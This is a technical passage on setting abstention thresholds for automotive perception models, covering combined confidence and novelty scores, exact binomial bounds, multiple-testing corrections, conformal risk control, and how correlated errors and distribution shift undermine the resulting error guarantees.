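*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the objects around the car, turns their estimated states over time into embeddings, and searches these for anomalies. Its training needs no labels. Such a monitor could in principle detect a car that moves strangely even when every single image looks ordinary.

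*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that these methods share a general weakness, which is that the distance between embeddings may not reflect the differences a monitor has to detect. Images of the same junction with a green light and a red light differ in only a few pixels, so their embeddings may be almost identical, while images of that junction in summer and winter may have very different embeddings.

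*EvoEye* (2026) instead predicts collisions directly. It combines signals from several modules of the driving software and learns from recorded scenarios. Over several rounds, feedback from the current monitor guides the addition of new scenarios. Its score should stay low for the tethered elephant, because an odd scene is not in itself a collision risk. However, a monitor trained this way may miss dangers that never occur in its scenarios, which similarity scores are meant to cover.

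### One rule for similarity and confidence

A developer with both kinds of score could set a threshold for each and abstain if either score is too low. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) extend Chow's rule to a weighted sum of the two scores and prove that this is better than separate thresholds when the exact probabilities are available.

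As before, an error costs 1 and abstaining on a familiar input costs $d$. Let $r(x)$ be the probability of an error if the input is familiar, $\pi$ the share of unfamiliar inputs, and $c$ the extra cost of answering on an unfamiliar input instead of abstaining. Let $g(x)$ be the likelihood of seeing $x$ among unfamiliar inputs divided by its likelihood among familiar ones. Comparing the expected costs of answering and abstaining shows that the system should answer when

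$$r(x) + c\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) < d$$

If there are no unfamiliar inputs, $\pi$ is zero and this reduces to Chow's rule. The table uses invented values with $d$ = 5%, $\pi$ = 1% and $c$ = 1.

| Reading | $r(x)$ | $g(x)$ | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign, ordinary scene | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.6% | Answer |
| Blurred sign, ordinary scene | 8% | 0.1 | 8.1% | Abstain |
| Clear sign, very odd scene | 0.5% | 10 | 10.6% | Abstain |
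| Slightly blurred sign, slightly odd scene | 3% | 3 | 6.0% | Abstain |

In the last row, neither term reaches 5% alone, so two separate thresholds of 5% would have accepted the reading. Franc and colleagues illustrated the advantage of a combined score on synthetic data, requiring each method to accept at least 70% of the familiar inputs and at most 20% of the unfamiliar ones. The combined score had an error rate of 13.3% on the familiar inputs it accepted, compared with 15.7% for a score based only on novelty. A score based only on the risk of error could not meet both limits.

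Nobody knows $g(x)$ on a real road, because it depends on how often each kind of unfamiliar input will occur. Developers therefore have to replace it with a similarity score and choose the score's weight by experiment.

A better detector of unfamiliar inputs can make abstention worse. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) compares the largest softmax probability with the energy score, which is computed from the logits. The energy score was better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but mainly because its values for misclassified familiar images were almost as high as for correctly classified ones. It was therefore the worse choice for a system that should reject both errors and unfamiliar inputs.

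Xia and Bouganis therefore keep the softmax probability $p$ as the main score and let a second score intervene only when it is unusually low. If the second score is $z$ standard deviations below its average on familiar data, their recommended settings give

$$C = -(1-p)\,\big(1 + e^{\,z-3}\big)$$

and the system abstains when $C$ is below a threshold. For an ordinary input ($z$ = 0), the last factor is 1.05, so the softmax probability alone decides. At $z$ = 6 the factor is 21. A reading with a probability of 0.98 then ranks no higher than an ordinary one with 0.60.

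In their tests on photographs, this method consistently matched or beat the softmax probability alone. But multiplication can miss the most confident errors. At $z$ = 6, the stop sign on the billboard, with a probability of 0.99, would rank the same as an ordinary reading of 0.80, which is probably low enough to reject. With a probability of 0.9999, it would rank the same as an ordinary reading of 0.998 and pass almost any threshold. The weighted sum avoids this because a high enough novelty term leads to abstention however small the estimated risk of error is.

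Both methods treat any answer on an unfamiliar input as harmful, because they define unfamiliar inputs as ones that belong to none of the model's classes. This suits an advertisement that the sign reader mistakes for a road sign, but not the speed-limit sign next to the elephant, which has a correct answer. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) argues for a single rule that aims to make the accepted answers reliable, whether the risk of error comes from a hard input or a changed one. This seems the more useful goal for a sign reader, and it affects how the developer should choose the weight. The labelled data should include strange scenes with valid signs, or the weight that performs best in the experiment will be so high that the car ignores those signs.

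## Choosing a threshold that meets a stated risk tolerance

The developer has to choose a threshold whether the system uses confidence scores, similarity scores or a weighted sum of the two. A tolerance for harm is easiest to state per hour of driving, but labelled data gives an error rate per answer. The developer therefore has to convert the hourly tolerance into a limit on the error rate per answer, and then show that a threshold meets that limit.

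### From harm per hour to errors per decision

A model that checks ten camera images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it reports a hazard in 0.1% of the images that contain none, it produces 36 false detections an hour. Nobody would want a car that braked that often. But the software normally filters detections before it brakes, for instance by ignoring an object that disappears in the next image or lies outside the car's path, and most false activations harm nobody. The expected harm per hour is

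$$H = N \cdot e \cdot a \cdot h$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions per hour, $e$ the error rate per decision, $a$ the chance that an error changes what the car does, and $h$ the chance that this change harms someone. Dividing the tolerated $H$ by the other three factors gives the tolerated error rate. All the values below are invented.

| | False braking | Missed hazard | Misread speed limit |
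|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated harm, $H$ | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 1 million hours |
| Decisions per hour, $N$ | 36,000 images | 0.001 real hazards | 20 signs |
| Error changes the car's action, $a$ | 1 in 1,000 | always | 1 in 2 |
| Changed action does harm, $h$ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerated error rate, $e$ | 0.00028% | 2% | 0.1% |

A false-detection rate of 0.1% is 360 times too high for the first column. For missed hazards, a rate of 2% is good enough, because real emergencies are rare and the driver or luck prevents most of the harm. An error rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether it is per image, per sign or per hazard.

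This calculation is weakest in its estimates of $a$ and $h$. If the filter lets through one false detection in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the tolerated error rate falls tenfold. A team could avoid these estimates by counting harmful events directly, but to establish a rate below one in 10 million hours, it would have to drive about 30 million hours without a harmful event. The conversion instead uses rates that a team can measure, but it requires some assumptions.

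The tolerated rate $e$ is the share of all decisions that are errors, including decisions on which the model abstains. To get a limit on selective risk, the developer divides $e$ by coverage. If the sign reader answers on 80% of signs, a limit of 0.1% of signs becomes 0.125% of answers. The default actions taken when the model abstains also cause harm, so the developer has to reserve part of the hourly tolerance for them.

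### How many answers it takes to establish a limit

At a threshold of 0.99, the invented sign reader made 3 errors in 600 answers, or 0.5%. This is weak evidence that its true error rate is below a limit of 1%, because a sign reader with a true error rate of 1% would make three or fewer errors in 600 answers about 15% of the time.

The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, takes luck into account. For $k$ errors in $n$ independent answers, it is the error rate $b$ at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only $\delta$:

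$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

With $\delta$ = 5%, three errors in 600 answers give a bound of about 1.3%, which is too high to establish a limit of 1%. Six errors in 1,200 answers give the same observed error rate, but the bound falls to 0.98%, just low enough to establish the limit.

If there are no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. These are the numbers of error-free answers that establish a limit with 95% confidence:

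| Limit on the error rate | Answers needed, all correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the test produces a single error, the first sample size in the table rises from 299 to 473. The table counts only accepted answers, so at 60% coverage a team needs about 5,000 labelled signs to get 2,995 accepted answers. Showing that a system meets the hypothetical limit for false braking would take 1.1 million accepted answers with no errors. A camera produces that many images in 30 hours, but those images are far from independent.

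### The 2017 search for a threshold

The bound applies to one threshold that the developer fixed in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv built it into a search for a good one. Their algorithm takes a finished classifier, any score, a limit $r^*$ on selective risk, a value for $\delta$ and $m$ labelled inputs:

1. Sort the inputs by score, and set the number of tests to $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$.
2. Place the threshold in the middle of the list, so that the classifier answers on the upper half.
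3. Count the errors among the accepted answers and calculate the exact bound, using $\delta/k$ instead of $\delta$.
4. If the bound is below $r^*$, move the threshold halfway down the remaining part of the list to accept more answers. Otherwise, move it halfway up.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all $k$ tests are done, and return the last threshold with its bound.

For 1,000 readings, the search takes ten tests. With $\delta$ = 5%, each test gets a 0.5% share, which raises the bound for three errors in 600 answers from 1.3% to 1.8%. The developer has to check the resulting bound, because it can be far from $r^*$ if the score ranks errors badly.

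Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the algorithm to ImageNet with a particularly strict $\delta$ of 0.1%. They used about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and as many again to test it. With the error rate limited to 2%, the network ResNet-50 answered on 59% of the test images, and 1.9% of its answers were wrong. An answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. Testing only the best guess is more relevant to driving, because a car must act on a single reading of a speed-limit sign. Coverage at the same error limit was then 26%. Networks have improved greatly since 2017, so these coverages are now mainly of historical interest, but the algorithm works with any classifier.

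Its proof seems to have a small gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although every threshold after the first depends on the results of earlier tests on the same data. By the tenth test, the search could have arrived at any of 512 thresholds. This probably matters little in practice, since neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers. In all 38 runs that Geifman and El-Yaniv report, across three datasets, the error rate on the test images stayed below the bound. Still, a team that has to defend its guarantee to a regulator may prefer a method without this gap.

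### The price of trying several thresholds

Suppose a developer tries 20 thresholds, each with a true selective risk just above the limit, and calculates a 95% bound for each. If the results were independent, at least one threshold would pass by luck 64% of the time. In practice, the answers given at different thresholds mostly overlap, so the figure would be lower, but it can still be well above the intended 5%.

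*Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact procedure. The developer lists candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration set and divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds (the Bonferroni correction). The system then uses the lowest threshold whose exact bound, at this smaller $\delta$, is within the limit. If none passes, it abstains on everything. With four thresholds and $\delta$ = 5%, each unsafe threshold has at most a 1.25% chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%.

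Applied to the four thresholds of the sign reader, it gives these bounds:

| Threshold | Coverage | Observed selective risk | Bound, only this threshold tested | Bound, all four tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

For a risk tolerance of 2%, a developer who chose the 0.95 threshold in advance could use it, but one who tested all four thresholds would have to use 0.99 and give up a quarter of the answers.

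Xu and colleagues compared results with and without the correction. Their task was to check whether an object mentioned by a vision-language model is in a photograph. They used 3,000 claims, one per image, split them at random into calibration and test halves 300 times, and set $\delta$ to 10%. In some versions, the system could recheck a doubtful claim by zooming in on parts of the image.

| Method | Coverage at a 5% limit | Test halves over the limit | Coverage at a 10% limit | Test halves over the limit |
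|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look, corrected | 14% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| One look, corrected for 119 settings | 4% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Second look if in doubt, corrected for 119 settings | 6% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Second look, no correction | 32% | 21% | 43% | 11% |
| Second look, threshold with no safety margin | 37% | 55% | 45% | 47% |
| Second look, old threshold | 47% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

Thresholds set with no margin for chance variation exceeded the limit about half the time, as expected. The corrected methods never exceeded it, which suggests that they are more cautious than necessary. The first two rows have identical scores, but correcting for 119 settings instead of one list of thresholds reduces coverage at the 5% limit from 14% to 4%.

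The last row matters for cars because a car gets a second look at every sign as it approaches. In this system, zooming in can raise a claim's score but never lower it, even when the claim is false. A threshold set on first-look scores therefore lets too many errors through. Setting the threshold on the scores the system has when it decides, after any second look, corrects this.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

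Much of the loss from the correction is avoidable. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tries to reject, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its risk is above the limit. The calibration set gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the hypothesis were true, and the threshold passes if the p-value is small enough. For answers that are either right or wrong, this is the same as checking that the exact bound is within the limit.

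The developer can test the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full $\delta$, and stop at the first failure, instead of dividing $\delta$ among them. For a tolerance of 2%, the sign reader's thresholds of 0.99 and 0.95 pass, with bounds of 1.3% and 1.8%, and 0.80 fails, with a bound of 3.1%. The developer can therefore use 0.95 and keep 80% coverage. Testing three thresholds requires no correction because a false pass can occur only if the first unsafe threshold in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most $\delta$.

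The order has to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set, and a bad order can leave a usable threshold uncertified. In the earlier variant with round plates on lorries, the reader made 12 errors in 600 answers at 0.99 and 14 in 800 at 0.95. If the tolerance is 3%, the test stops at 0.99, where the bound is 3.2%, and certifies nothing, although 0.95 would have passed on its own with a bound of 2.7%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, which share $\delta$ equally. With starts at 0.99 and 0.95, each gets half of $\delta$. The bound at 0.95 rises to 2.9%, which still passes.

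The framework can also handle several limits at once, such as one for false activations and another for missed detections. A threshold must then pass the test for each limit. If the limits conflict, no threshold passes, and the team needs a better model or score.

### Four guarantees that are easy to confuse

The methods so far limit selective risk with high probability. Others limit different rates, and the word "guarantee" appears in all of them.

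| Guarantee | Rate that it limits | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk with high probability | Wrong answers among those given | For all but a share $\delta$ of calibration sets |
| Set coverage | Sets of candidates that omit the true answer | On average over calibration sets |
| Expected loss | Average loss per input | On average over calibration sets |
| Missed hazards | Real hazards without a warning | On average over calibration sets |

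Set coverage comes from conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers instead of one. For each calibration reading, the developer records the probability that the model gave to the true class, then picks a cut-off that about 95% of these probabilities reach. If the cut-off is 0.30, the set for a new sign contains every class with a probability of at least 0.30. A sign with probabilities of 0.62 for "50" and 0.37 for "80" gets a set containing both. If "50" has 0.62 and two other limits have 0.19 each, the set contains only "50". Over many signs, at least 95% of the sets contain the true class if the new signs resemble the calibration ones.

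A car may well treat a set with one member as an answer and abstain otherwise. Set coverage of 95% does not guarantee that at most 5% of those answers are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 sets omit the true class, set coverage is 95%. But if only 500 of the sets have one member, all 50 omissions could be among them, and selective risk would then be 10%.

Conformal risk control extends the idea from sets to other losses. It works when the loss is monotone, meaning that a stricter threshold never increases it. One such loss counts 1 for a wrong accepted answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions. For $n$ calibration inputs, the method chooses the lowest threshold at which

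$$\frac{\text{sum of losses} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. With 1,000 readings and a limit of 1%, up to nine errors are allowed, so the sign reader can use 0.95, where it made eight. This loss is the error rate per decision, $e$, from the risk budget, which makes the method convenient for a team that works from a tolerated harm rate.

*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) covers segmentation, where the loss is the share of a region's true pixels that the network misses. The guarantee limits the average loss over images. An average loss of 10% could come from missing a tenth of every pedestrian or from missing one pedestrian in ten completely, and the second is much worse for a car.

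### Why average guarantees fit selective risk badly

Conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk does not meet this condition, because a stricter threshold can raise it, as happened with the lorry plates. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that for some non-monotone losses, the method's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

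*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses a loss that is 1 for accepting a wrong answer, 0 for accepting a right one, and $\alpha$ for abstaining. The average loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when selective risk is at most $\alpha$. The difficulty is that the loss for a right answer rises from 0 to $\alpha$ when a stricter threshold removes that answer.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a standard way to make a loss monotone, which is to replace its value at each threshold with the worst value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. With this method, no threshold would pass here. Every right answer would count as $\alpha$ at any threshold, because some stricter threshold always rejects it, and every wrong answer would count as $\alpha$ or 1, so the average could never fall below $\alpha$. *Conformal Risk Control*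 warns that the method works well only for losses that are already nearly monotone.

Angelopoulos takes another route and asks how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration reading is left out. Let $K$ be the largest such move, counted in places on the sorted list. If the developer picks the lowest threshold with an observed selective risk of at most $\alpha$, the expected error rate among accepted answers is at most

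$$\alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

The developer can estimate the average of $K$ by drawing repeated samples from the calibration data. This average tends to be small when the score ranks errors well.

The extra term can still be large compared with a strict limit. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1% and leaving out one wrong reading lets the threshold move 25 places. With 1,000 readings, the extra term is about 5 percentage points, five times the limit. With 100,000 readings, it falls to 0.05 points. A team with a modest amount of data and a strict tolerance would do better with the exact bound and a fixed order of tests.

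### Limiting missed hazards in a driver-warning system

For a warning system, the share of real hazards it misses matters more than the error rate among its answers. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) limit this share directly in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their system predicts where other road users will be and calculates a safety score, which is essentially the predicted distance to the nearest one. It warns the driver if the score is too low.

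To set the threshold, the developer collects examples in which another road user really did come too close and looks up the score that the system gave each one. The system then warns whenever a new score is no higher than a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of these. If there are $M$ unsafe examples, the probability of missing a hazard is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

The calculation uses only examples of dangerous situations, so a developer can collect these on purpose without invalidating the guarantee, as long as they resemble the ones that occur on the road.

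For a limit of 5%, the method needs at least 20 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues recommend about 30. With 30, the system warns unless the new score is higher than all the stored scores. A new unsafe example is equally likely to hold any rank among the 31 scores, so the chance of missing it is 1/31, or 3.2%.

That figure is an average over all the sets of 30 examples that a developer might collect. Each set produces a threshold with its own true miss rate, which has a 21% chance ($0.95^{30}$) of being above 5%. About one developer in five would therefore deploy a system that misses more than 5% of hazards. Using the same rule with 59 examples reduces this to one in twenty. Luo and colleagues make the saving look larger because they compare their method with a general bound that would require about 600 examples at this limit. The invented budget's 2% limit on missed hazards would require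 at least 50 examples for the average guarantee and 149 for 95% confidence.

Luo and colleagues tested the system on two sets of recorded drives: nuScenes, which has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and a Lyft dataset with about 16,000 scenes. They took one trajectory per scene to keep the examples independent, which left 50 to 70 unsafe examples for setting the threshold on nuScenes and about 50 on Lyft. They split the data at random 100 times, and the average miss rate always stayed within the bound. On nuScenes, well under 1% of safe situations triggered a warning.

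These are good results for so little data, but "unsafe" here meant too close by a chosen measure of distance, not a collision. The miss rate also varied between trials. At $\varepsilon$ = 6% on the Lyft data, Luo and colleagues report a variance of 0.0014, which they call very low, but this corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. A miss rate of 10% in one of the 100 trials would therefore not have been unusual. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a spread of that size.

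A system can also meet a limit on misses and still be useless. In a second experiment, on a robot that picks up objects, Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system gave false warnings in 90% to 95% of safe cases. A strict limit also causes many false warnings when there are too few unsafe examples. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of warning rules, the false-warning rate must be at least $1-(M+1)\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of unsafe examples and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the miss rate. With 50 unsafe examples and a limit of 0.1%, the false-warning rate is at least about 95%.

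The guarantee covers each hazard separately, so misses can still coincide. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to individual drivers, who rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. The same concern applies to a carmaker that sells the same software to a million people.

### A second threshold from an ROC curve

Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose two thresholds for perception in autonomous systems. The first uses the conformal method to provide coverage for prediction sets. The second determines when the system abstains. They choose it from an ROC curve, which plots the share of bad predictions that each threshold catches against the share of good predictions that it rejects, by taking the threshold with the largest difference between these shares.

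This second threshold does not limit any error rate, because no limit enters the calculation. For the sign reader, taking wrong readings as the bad ones, the criterion works out as follows:

| Threshold | Wrong readings rejected | Right readings rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| 0.95 | 84% | 17% | 67 points |
| 0.99 | 94% | 37% | 57 points |

The method picks a threshold of 0.95, which gives a selective risk of 1.0%. It would pick the same threshold if the tolerance were 5% or 0.1%. The choice also doesn't depend on how common errors are. If the sign reader got one sign in five wrong instead of one in twenty, and each row kept the same share of all wrong readings and of all right ones, the threshold would still be 0.95, but selective risk would be 4.6%. The criterion gives a percentage of the wrong readings the same weight as an equal percentage of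 the right ones, which is an arbitrary choice for a car.

Kumar and colleagues calculate the calibration scores from the probability of the true class, but the true class is unknown when the car has to decide, and they do not specify which class to use instead. If the car uses its predicted class, its scores on the road differ from those used to set the threshold, much as in the second-look test by Xu and colleagues.

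Kumar and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the three-dimensional object shapes of ModelNet40 rather than on driving scenes. They added artificial rain, fog, snow and motion blur. Abstention on CIFAR-100 rose from 27% to 58% as the blur got worse, and on ImageNet it was around 50% or more in all conditions. The prediction sets on ImageNet grew from an average of 9 classes to 21, which would be too vague to act on in most driving functions. The sets were meant to contain the correct class 90% of the time, but under heavy blur on CIFAR-100 they did so only 77% of the time, because the guarantee does not extend to changed conditions. Kumar and colleagues do not report the error rate among the accepted answers, so it is unclear whether the second threshold met any particular tolerance.

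### Segmentation with a threshold for each class

A single error limit over all pixels can hide a high error rate in a safety-critical class, because road and sky fill most of an image. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, a 2026 paper, sets a separate threshold for each predicted class. It accepts a pixel only if two uncertainty scores are low enough, one for ambiguity in the image and one for the model's own uncertainty.

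For each class and score, the method picks the most permissive threshold that keeps the observed error rate on the calibration pixels within the limit, with no safety margin. The paper claims to control the error rate only on average and up to sampling variability, which is weaker than the word "guarantees" in its title suggests. Because the error rate on the calibration data is right at the limit, the error rate on new data will probably exceed the limit about half the time, as it did for the threshold without a safety margin in the test by Xu and colleagues.

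The main test used street scenes that the researchers filmed from bicycles in Lisbon, with three classes. At a limit of 1%, the paper reports these error rates among the accepted pixels:

| Network | Path | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.5% | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| Mask2Former | 1.3% | 65.0% | 1.1% |
| SegFormer | 98.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Three of the nine figures, one for each network, are far above the limit, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Without abstention, 93% of the pixels that SegFormer labelled as path were correct, so rejecting fewer than 1% of them, as the paper reports, cannot leave a set that is 98% wrong. The object figures for the other two networks have the same problem. The table may contain a mistake or use a different definition of risk from the text, so it is poor evidence of how badly such thresholds fail.

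The labels also add some uncertainty. Two other neural networks and an image-processing step produced them, and people checked only a subset, so some predictions counted as errors may be correct.

Separate limits for each class are a good idea for vehicles in any case, and a team could combine them with the exact bound if it divided $\delta$ among the classes as well as the thresholds. It would also have to count images or scenes instead of pixels, because a network that misclassifies a pedestrian as background gets thousands of neighbouring pixels wrong. The paper's millions of calibration pixels may therefore amount to only a few thousand independent examples, and far fewer for a rare class.

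## Why a threshold can fail in other conditions

The guarantees assume that the calibration data and the road data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the readings would not change the probability of any sequence. If a developer added one new road reading to 1,000 calibration readings, its score would then be equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks. The exact binomial bound needs slightly more, because it assumes that the readings are independent and come from a source that does not change. Data from real roads rarely satisfy either condition for long. Neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together, and so do successive images from one drive.

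### What an hour of images is worth

Suppose the 36,000 images that a camera takes in an hour come from 200 encounters with a sign or another vehicle, each lasting 180 images. If the model misreads an object in one image, it will probably misread it in the next one too. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Here $m$ is the number of images per encounter and $r$ is the correlation between errors in two images of the same encounter. At $r = 0$ the errors are unrelated, and at $r = 1$ the model gets the images in each encounter either all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent samples that would be equally informative.

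With $r$ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 179 × 0.8 = 144.2, so the 36,000 images are equivalent to about 250 independent samples. That is too few to establish a 1% error limit with 95% confidence, which takes 299 independent samples even if the model makes no errors.

| Correlation $r$ | Independent samples | Bound if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36,000 | 0.008% |
| 0.1 | 1,905 | 0.16% |
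| 0.5 | 398 | 0.75% |
| 0.8 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% |

At $r$ = 0.8, a team that treated the images as independent would claim a bound 144 times lower than the data support. The table also shows that labelling all 180 images per encounter, instead of one, raises the effective number of samples only from 200 to 250. Another 40 encounters, which take 12 minutes to drive, would be enough to reach the 1% limit.

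$r$ is hard to estimate because it describes how errors cluster, and a test without errors contains no information about that. The team could measure it at a looser threshold, where the model does make errors, but the same value may not apply at the stricter one. Assuming $r$ = 1 and counting only encounters is simpler and safer. This may still be optimistic, since encounters on the same road on the same evening share their weather and light.

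Clustered errors also affect the car differently from scattered ones, even at the same error rate. A rate of 1% could be 360 misread images scattered over the hour, or two encounters that the model misreads from start to finish. A filter that ignores objects that vanish in the next image removes most of the scattered errors, but neither of the misread encounters.

### Wet nights in a good average

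The invented sign reader has a selective risk of 1.0% and a coverage of 80% at a threshold of 0.95. Suppose a much larger test of 25,000 readings gives the same rates, and the team separates the readings taken on wet nights from the rest.

| | Wet nights | All other conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 1,500 | 23,500 | 25,000 |
| Wrong without a threshold | 12.0% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers at 0.95 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
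| Wrong among these answers | 10.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The reader meets a 1% limit on average, but on wet nights one in ten of its answers is wrong, and more than half of its errors occur then. Wet nights supply 5% of the answers in the test. If they supplied 30%, as they might for a driver who commutes after dark in a rainy November, selective risk would rise to 3.5%, even though the reader, the threshold and the error rate in each condition stayed the same.

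Abstention widened the gap in error rate between wet nights and other conditions from 7 to 10 percentage points. It cut the error rate in other conditions to about a ninth of its original value. On wet nights, it discarded a third of the readings but cut the error rate by only an eighth, because the score barely separates wrong readings from correct ones in those conditions. The readings it rejects on wet nights are wrong 15% of the time, not much more often than those it accepts.

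Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that abstention can widen gaps between groups in this way, and Fisch and colleagues cite that paper as a warning about unreliable confidence scores. More recent evidence on a changing mix of groups comes from language models. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a single threshold for multiple-choice questions and then changed the proportions of the groups. The error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Although they call the method conformal risk control, it sets the threshold with the exact binomial bound, which includes a safety margin for chance but does not protect against a different mix.

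### Different limits for different manoeuvres

Driving models also vary a good deal between situations. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that takes camera images and returns a planned path with a written explanation. They ran it on 1,996 recorded clips under eight image disturbances, including noise, fog and darkening, which gave 15,968 pairs of clip and disturbance. The study measures tolerance of noise and involves no abstention, but variation between situations also makes it difficult for a developer to set a single cut-off for image quality.

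For each manoeuvre, they tested noise levels of 10, 30, 50 and 70 to find the strongest at which the path's average error stayed within 15% of its error on clean images. The last column of the table covers the cases in which a disturbance changed the model's explanation, and gives the share whose path deviation fell in the two most severe of six bands.

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Error on clean images | Noise limit | Severe deviations |
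|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 13.6% |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signals | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersections | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 8.8% |

The limit for all manoeuvres together was 50, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj consider needlessly strict for four of them. Their case is weaker than it appears. Across all clips in the table, the average error at a noise level of 70 was 2.214 metres and the permitted error was 2.209 metres, so the overall limit would have been 70 if the error had been 5 millimetres lower. The confidence interval for the lane-keeping limit runs from 10 to 70, the whole range they tested. A 15% margin also allows an extra 37 centimetres of error at stop signals but only 20 in lane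 keeping, which favours manoeuvres that the model already handled less accurately.

The last column seems more informative. The model's decisions at stop signals tolerate strong noise because the signals stand out, but when a decision does change, the model may drive on where it should have stopped. Lane keeping degrades earlier and more gently. A team that set thresholds by error rate alone would miss this difference in harm. A limit set for one disturbance also does not carry over to another, because fog did the most damage at stop signals and in passing, while heavy noise did the most in nudging. Each clip appears in up to eight disturbed versions, so the design effect applies to the percentages in the table too.

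### Fog, unknown signs and a new camera

Distribution shift can affect coverage, selective risk or both, depending on what has changed. The next table applies several changes to the sign reader at a threshold of 0.95. The fog figures are assumed. The unknown-sign case adds 20 signs of a type the reader has no class for to every 1,000 familiar ones, and 12 of those 20 score above the threshold. The new camera moves every reading up or down by one score band.

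| Change | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.0% |
| Fog that lowers the scores | 50% | 1.0% |
| Fog that leaves the scores high | 80% | 4.0% |
| Signs of an unknown type | 80% | 2.5% |
| New camera that raises the scores | 92% | 2.2% |
| New camera that lowers the scores | 60% | 0.5% |

A carmaker can measure coverage on the road without labels, but it needs labels to measure selective risk. It would notice coverage falling to 50% in fog, where the threshold is working as intended. It would not notice a problem with unknown signs or the second kind of fog until someone checked the answers, because coverage stays the same. The camera that raises the scores also raises coverage, which could be mistaken for an improvement. Any large rise or fall in coverage is therefore a reason to collect labels.

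New cameras are the easiest of these changes to handle because the carmaker knows when it will fit them and can choose a new threshold beforehand. Weather can change during a drive, and new kinds of objects can appear without warning.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tests a case close to the harmless kind of fog. The vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 images from each video and then with only six. The confidence threshold was 0.71 both times.

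| | Up to 18 images | 6 images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Ortiz considers this a failure because the model's average stated confidence fell by only 3% when it lost two thirds of its images. That seems too harsh, since six images were enough for most of the questions, and a confidence score should follow the chance of being right, which fell only slightly. The threshold kept the error rate steady by reducing coverage, as a developer would want. However, with 15 wrong answers out of 161, the true selective risk could be from about 5% to 15%.

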